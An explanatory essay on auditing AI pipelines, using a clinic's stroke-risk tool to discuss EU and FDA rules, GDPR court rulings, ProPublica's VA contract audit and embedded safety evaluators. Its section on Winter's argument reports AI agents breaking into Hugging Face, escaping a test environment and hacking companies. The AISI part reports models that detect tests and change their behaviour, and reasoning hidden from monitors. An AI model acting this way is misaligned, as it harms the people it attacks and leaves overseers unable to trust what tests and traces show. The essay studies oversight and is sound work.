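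*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the code as turning an earlier request by researchers into a filing to the AI Office. The request came from the joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, and it asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Constantin is right that the report now has an official recipient, but the code asks for less than the paper did. It mentions legibility as an example and sets no test, score or minimum level.

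Legibility is also narrower than monitorability, since a readable trace can still mislead an auditor, as some of Astra's could in OpenAI's health test. The code's general wording about the effectiveness of safety measures is broad enough to cover this problem, so a careful developer would report it, but one that looked only at the example might decide it had nothing to report.

The code does not require a developer to preserve readable reasoning either. Measure 5.1 includes emerging techniques for making the chain of thought transparent among its examples of ways to reduce risk, but a developer may choose other measures.

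None of this gives the clinic a record of its own patient. The AI Office needs to know about the model in general, so neither a trace from one stroke assessment nor the table would satisfy the code. The code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the clinic might never learn that its supplier had reported a decline in monitorability.

### The Dun and Bradstreet ruling

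European data protection law is more useful to an individual patient. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun and Bradstreet had found that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The customer asked how the agency had reached that conclusion.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that this includes an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell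 people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that objects because of trade secrets must let an authority or court weigh the competing interests.

The clinic could base an explanation of this kind on its table:

```
The system recorded that you are 67 and have
hypertension and diabetes. It gave one point for
each, for a total of 3. It recommends anticoagulants
for men who score 2 or more. If it had recorded
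neither hypertension nor diabetes, you would have
scored 1 and it would not have recommended them.
```

The patient would see at once that his age was wrong and his stroke was missing. The Court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision, and here the patient may be better than the doctor at spotting such errors. Software can also reliably produce the last sentence by changing the table and rerunning the scoring program.

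A raw reasoning trace would be a poor substitute, because it may run to many pages and still leave out what influenced the answer. The word "actually" matters because a plausible rationale that the system did not follow does not describe the principles it applied.

An explanation based on the table can fail the same requirement. If the model that writes the recommendation ignored the score and followed another doctor's advice in the notes, the explanation above would be false, even if it was clear. The clinic would need some assurance, from either the pipeline's design or editing tests, that the table determines the result. Faithfulness, which researchers treat as a technical property, therefore affects whether the clinic has told the patient the truth.

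The right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor considers the recommendation and makes the decision, the right may not apply. The clinic's argument for that exemption would be weaker if the doctor approved every recommendation, because under the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling a score can count as the decision when someone else relies on it heavily. Even if the right does not apply, the patient can ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the age and conditions the pipeline recorded.

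### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, showing the basis for a recommendation can help keep software out of medical device regulation altogether. Congress set the conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies them in guidance that it last revised in January 2026. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
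2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The stroke pipeline meets the first criterion because it reads notes. It would fail that criterion if it analysed the heart's electrical signals to detect atrial fibrillation, and it would fail the third if it sent its recommendation straight to the patient.

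For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, required inputs, logic, underlying data and test results. The output should also give the professional relevant information about the patient and point out missing or unexpected values. An entry reading "earlier stroke: none found in clinic notes from 2024 to 2026" would do this, unlike a blank field that the program silently counted as "no".

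The table, the published scoring rule and links to the notes would therefore give a doctor much more of what they need than a bare instruction to start anticoagulants. A reasoning trace falls somewhere in between, because the doctor can read it but it may not contain the real basis for the recommendation. The developer would also have to describe the extraction model and how it was tested, since the doctor can't tell from the table how often the model misses a stroke.

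The test concerns whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review the basis, not whether they do review it or how many errors they find. Time matters too, because a doctor who has to act within minutes may be unable to review anything. Doctors choosing an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation usually have time to read the notes.

The 2026 revision made the FDA's approach more permissive. The 2022 version treated a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular condition, as a reason to regulate the software. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. The stroke pipeline's developer would still have to show that its score and advice fit that policy. Good artifacts help the software meet the fourth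 criterion, but they cannot make up for failing another.

The American rule gives developers a commercial reason to show their intermediate results, because a product that fails the test can be regulated as a device. In Europe, a provider may have to give the doctor an interpretable output because its product is regulated, but supplying one doesn't exempt the product from regulation.

### Winter's argument for AI that people can scrutinise

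These rules mostly assume that somebody can find out what a system did. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) and Cullen O'Keefe argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI and, according to the institute itself (LawAI, 2026), advised the AI Office on the code of practice.

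The article opens with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department. Google's Gemini escaped a test environment and hacked several companies. Winter and O'Keefe call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy", which in law implies an agreement and a shared purpose. If the agents had coordinated through unreadable vectors instead of written messages, investigators would have had to infer any common plan from the break-in itself.

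Such words are hard to apply to software. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that present law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so they have no laws to break. For now, a court would have to hold a company or an individual responsible. Traces could still be important evidence. If a developer had stored a trace in which its agent wrote that it planned to tamper with a log, a court could ask what the developer knew and why it did not act.

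Two critics had already questioned this way of describing the incidents. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argued that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objected to the industry's habit of reading intentions into whatever a model does. On this view, investigators should ask who gave the agents access and who approved the test, and a log of human decisions may matter more than a reasoning trace.

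This objection is a stronger argument against talking about an agent's guilt than against requiring records. An investigator can use a trace to establish what information an agent had and which steps it considered without deciding whether it intended anything. But treating the trace as a confession would be the mistake Salvaggio describes.

Another objection is that people can hold someone accountable without understanding the model. Nobody needs to understand it to check a Lean proof or a patient's age. A readable model also doesn't guarantee accountability, since a clinic could use one on the wrong patients and give nobody the authority to stop it. This is a good argument against requiring readable reasoning for a pipeline whose outputs can be checked. It is weaker for an agent that acts over many hours, because there may be no simple output to check and an investigator also needs to know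 the purpose of the agent's actions.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that monitoring is valuable because models need to think in steps to solve complex problems. Models have less need to write those steps down as they get better at predicting text, and a rule against looped transformers would not change that. A rule that kept reasoning readable by preserving this need might also restrict improvements that developers want for other reasons.

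A legal demand for scrutiny could discourage companies from writing things down. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), an analysis of an incident's root cause helps engineers fix a system but also gives plaintiffs evidence that its design was defective. Celone and colleagues argue that companies therefore produce too few formal records of incidents, which also deprives their boards of information needed for oversight. The clinic's supplier faces the same incentive, because a document showing that template 17 misreads old letters would help it find the affected patients but would also help them sue.

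Laws that require only a report leave much of this incentive in place. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and then delete the traces and artifacts an investigator would need, unless another legal duty required it to preserve them.

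## Auditing a pipeline built from several suppliers' parts

The clinic's supplier may be reluctant to document the flaw in template 17, and may not fully understand it. The supplier wrote the template, but another company trained the model that reads the notes, and the clinic decides what to do with the score. If the patient with the misread age complains, each organisation can point to something another one did.

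In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described such arrangements as algorithmic supply chains, in which separate organisations produce a result together by passing data to one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits them with the point that, as systems become more modular, responsibility for building and running them is spread across many actors. Cobbe and colleagues also used the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see who else is involved.

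*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returns to four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: too many people contribute to a system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and owners refuse liability. In a supply chain, the contributors also work for different firms, so no manager can order all of them to hand over their records.

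### Three organisations and one wrong age

| | What it decides | What it usually holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | how to train the model and when to replace it | the model and the full reasoning trace | what happened to the patient |
| Pipeline builder | the prompts, the table's fields and the scoring program | the templates, the run log and its own test results | how the developer trained the model |
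| Clinic | which patients to assess and whether to follow the advice | the notes, the doctor's decision and any complaint | the prompts and the trace |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why responsibility fragments in a chain of suppliers. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A firm may not know that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when one firm's technology interacts with another's.

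Suppose the developer releases a version of the model that uses an age stated in the text rather than calculating it from the date of birth, and the builder's template puts the oldest documents first. Each choice could pass its maker's own tests, but together they lead the model to take the patient's age from the oldest note ("this 67-year-old man"). Neither firm would find the cause in its own records, because the error comes from the combination.

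The paper suggests dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. In this example, the developer could have announced the change, the builder could have tested the new version on old letters, and the clinic could have compared the age with its registration system. The approach is sensible, but it requires records from all three.

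### The SCHUFA ruling

A firm early in the chain can argue that it only supplied information and somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position after a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal the factors it had used and their weights. It added that its business customers made the decisions.

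If the law had accepted that argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a GDPR exception applies, and the agency owes the person an explanation.

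The ruling depends on how lenders use the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU court relied on this description. If one lender follows the score in 98 of 100 applications and another in only 60, the score probably counts as a decision when the first lender uses it, but this is arguable for the second because the Court set no percentage. An auditor may therefore need the lender's records to determine SCHUFA's obligations to a borrower.

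The SCHUFA ruling could apply to a pipeline builder if the clinic's doctors followed nearly every recommendation. It would be harder to apply to the model developer, whose model supplied an age and some diagnoses but no assessment of the patient.

### ProPublica's audit of the Veterans Affairs tool

In June 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined from outside a multi-supplier pipeline built to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), built it on models trained by OpenAI, and VA officials decided what to do with the results. Lavingia finished the first version on his second day on the job, and the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation.

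According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), a source gave the reporters a memory card with the code and some of its early results. Lavingia also published a version of the script. The model first extracted details from each contract, such as its number and total value. In a second pass, it judged whether the contract was "munchable" and wrote a justification.

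| Artifact | What ProPublica and its experts found |
|---|---|
| Code | In both passes, the model saw only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words |
| Prompt for extraction | It included irrelevant instructions about what to cancel |
| Prompt for the judgement | It left key terms such as "core medical/benefits" undefined, and every clarification based on past errors addressed contracts the model had failed to flag |
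| Extracted values | The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars |
| Written justifications | Nearly all mentioned direct patient care, and a third stated that VA staff could do the work themselves |

Stored intermediate results can reveal errors like the one the model made on a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model entered "not found" in every field but still flagged the contract because it had no evidence that the work involved clinical support. A rule that stopped the pipeline when the fields were empty would have prevented this error. Sorting the extracted values would also have shown that $34 million appeared about 1,100 times.

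The justifications are weaker evidence because they may be unfaithful. To find out whether the line about in-house work mattered, somebody would have had to remove it from the prompt and rerun the same model.

Several parties in the chain share responsibility for the wrong values. OpenAI's model misread the contracts, but Lavingia had asked it for figures that were already in public databases. Lavingia told the reporters that the VA's existing contract had left no choice but to use an older model. An auditor who read only the prompt would not have learned of that constraint.

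The code also did not record what happened after the tool produced its list. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and the reporters matched at least two dozen of them to the list. A match does not prove that the tool caused the cancellation, because officials may have had other reasons. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The department described multiple reviews by experts and senior staff. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decisions.

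An email sent before Lavingia's analysis had limited staff to 255 characters when they defended a contract. It suggests that earlier reviews could be cursory, but it does not show how anyone reviewed this list. To learn more, the reporters searched public contracting websites, spoke to people who knew what the contracts did, and interviewed Lavingia. The records of DOGE's savings were also incomplete. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that some published savings estimates across government were incorrect or lacked supporting evidence.

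### Repeating a run after the supplier changes the model

Lavingia's published script is not enough to reproduce the results, because the answers also depended on particular OpenAI models. Anyone who runs the script with a current model is testing a different pipeline. Results can change a lot even within a few months. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version.

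An unchanged model may not repeat itself either, since it usually picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose the clinic's extraction model misreads the patient's age in 30% of runs. An auditor who reruns it once has a 70% chance of getting the right age and might wrongly conclude that the model was not at fault. In ten runs, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 97%:

```
1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97
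```

This works only if the auditor can still run the original version. If the developer has replaced version 4.2 with version 4.3, ten correct answers from the new model are no evidence of how often the old one failed.

A builder can ask the model's developer for a version that stays fixed, notice before any change, and access to the old model for as long as patients may complain. The builder can also use an open-weight model and keep a copy. If the builder has done neither, an auditor can still check the stored table against the notes, but may never learn why the model produced 67.

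### Trade secrets and privacy

The builder could refuse to reveal template 17 for the same reason SCHUFA gave for withholding its weights. Publishing the template would let competitors copy it, but the builder could show it to auditors without publishing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to control access for auditors inside an AI developer, including different levels of access for different people, time limits, and a "clean room" where auditors work on sensitive material under controlled conditions.

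The clinic's auditor could use a clean room to read the template on the builder's premises, test it on old letters and leave with only the findings. The clinic would then have to trust the auditor's account of evidence it could not see. Gomez and colleagues also note that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the security risk.

Privacy law creates a different problem, because the most useful evidence in the clinic's case is a patient's medical history. Article 5 of the GDPR, which the SCHUFA judgment quotes, limits personal data to what an organisation needs and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It also requires the organisation to be able to show that it has followed these rules, and the data may be the best proof.

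SCHUFA's case shows how erasure can conflict with auditing. The agency told the Court that it had already erased the disputed score, and argued that it had done enough and the questions before the Court were no longer relevant. OQ had asked for erasure, among other things, but it also removed the number an auditor would want to recalculate.

Patient privacy is harder to protect when a pipeline has several suppliers, because the clinic, the pipeline's builder and the model's developer may each keep a copy of the same notes. They could agree that the clinic keeps the notes, the builder keeps the table with a code number in place of each name, and the developer deletes everything once the model has answered. An auditor could still find a wrong age in the table and trace it to a line in the notes, but couldn't read the reasoning trace because the developer would have deleted it.

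### Records written to satisfy an auditor

People who know what an auditor will check may change the records instead of the work. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered data on a large scale to meet their performance targets, then changed the data back after the audit.

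An auditor who saw the data only on the day of the audit would find nothing wrong. A tamper-evident log of every edit would show both sets of changes, if employees could not change the data outside the logged system.

Fifty-eight respondents also agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some mentioned colleagues who had become more careful with data. The respondents came from a paid online platform, most had five years' experience or less, and the questions covered algorithmic systems in general. The survey is good evidence that evasion happens, but not a good measure of how common it is among builders of language-model pipelines.

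Builders can distort records without falsifying anything. Suppose the clinic's auditor measures the share of table entries that cite a line in the notes. The builder then instructs the model to cite a line for every entry, and the share rises to 100%. But when the model guesses an entry, it now attaches the most plausible line it can find. The auditor would learn more by reading the cited lines for a random sample of entries than by counting all the citations.

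### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most extensive audits of model developers now take place inside the companies. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

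Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks.

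A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, each with its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of these pilots whose detailed terms are public. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that pilot's disclosure rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
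|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months |
| Access | about the same tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| What the company can have removed | information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
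| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What the evaluators can tell the public | whether they consider a redaction justified | how redactions, or a refusal to confirm something, limit their conclusions |

In the Veterans Affairs case, the reporters learned about the constraint on the choice of model from an interview, not from the code. Under the rule about conversations, an Apollo evaluator who learned something similar from an OpenAI employee would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence before publishing it.

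OpenAI's other pilots are also limited to particular questions. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

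OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of this promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes them as much more restrictive. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

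Giving evaluators broad access does not guarantee that other people can inspect the evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. In November, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by METR's account, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not see many of the intermediate results behind the estimate.

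A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that the committee could still see it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

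Redactions matter less when evaluators can state that the redactions removed nothing important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and raw reasoning traces. METR stated that, apart from any redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

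None of these evaluators will check the clinic's table. They could warn the clinic about a fault in the model it uses, but Gomez and colleagues observe that findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about a company's systems or governance. The clinic would need to know which version the evaluators had tested and whether its supplier still used that version.

### What AISI expects for audits and investigations

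Even evaluators with full access may find their work harder in future. For *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's report of May 2026, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, and reviewed the literature. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of the report, adds that existing methods largely work well for today's systems, but newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the expected losses.

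The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Leading models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour, so an auditor examining a model before release may see behaviour that customers will not. Incidents would be harder to investigate if models reasoned in hidden internal states, since METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on written traces. Some of the decline in oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that auditors depend on.

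AISI also counts messages between AI systems as a source of evidence. In a supply chain, those systems may belong to different companies, so an investigator might have to get each company's side of an exchange separately.

The experts disagreed about how serious the losses would be. Their disputes included whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, whether monitoring a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm, and whether staged tests of misbehaviour are meaningful. Interviews can show what informed people expect, but not how quickly it will happen. AISI's December measurements found several of these properties weakening, which supports the direction of the forecast.

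Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, design models to preserve those properties, and invest in newer methods as a fallback. A clinic cannot do any of this itself, but it could require such reporting when choosing a supplier.
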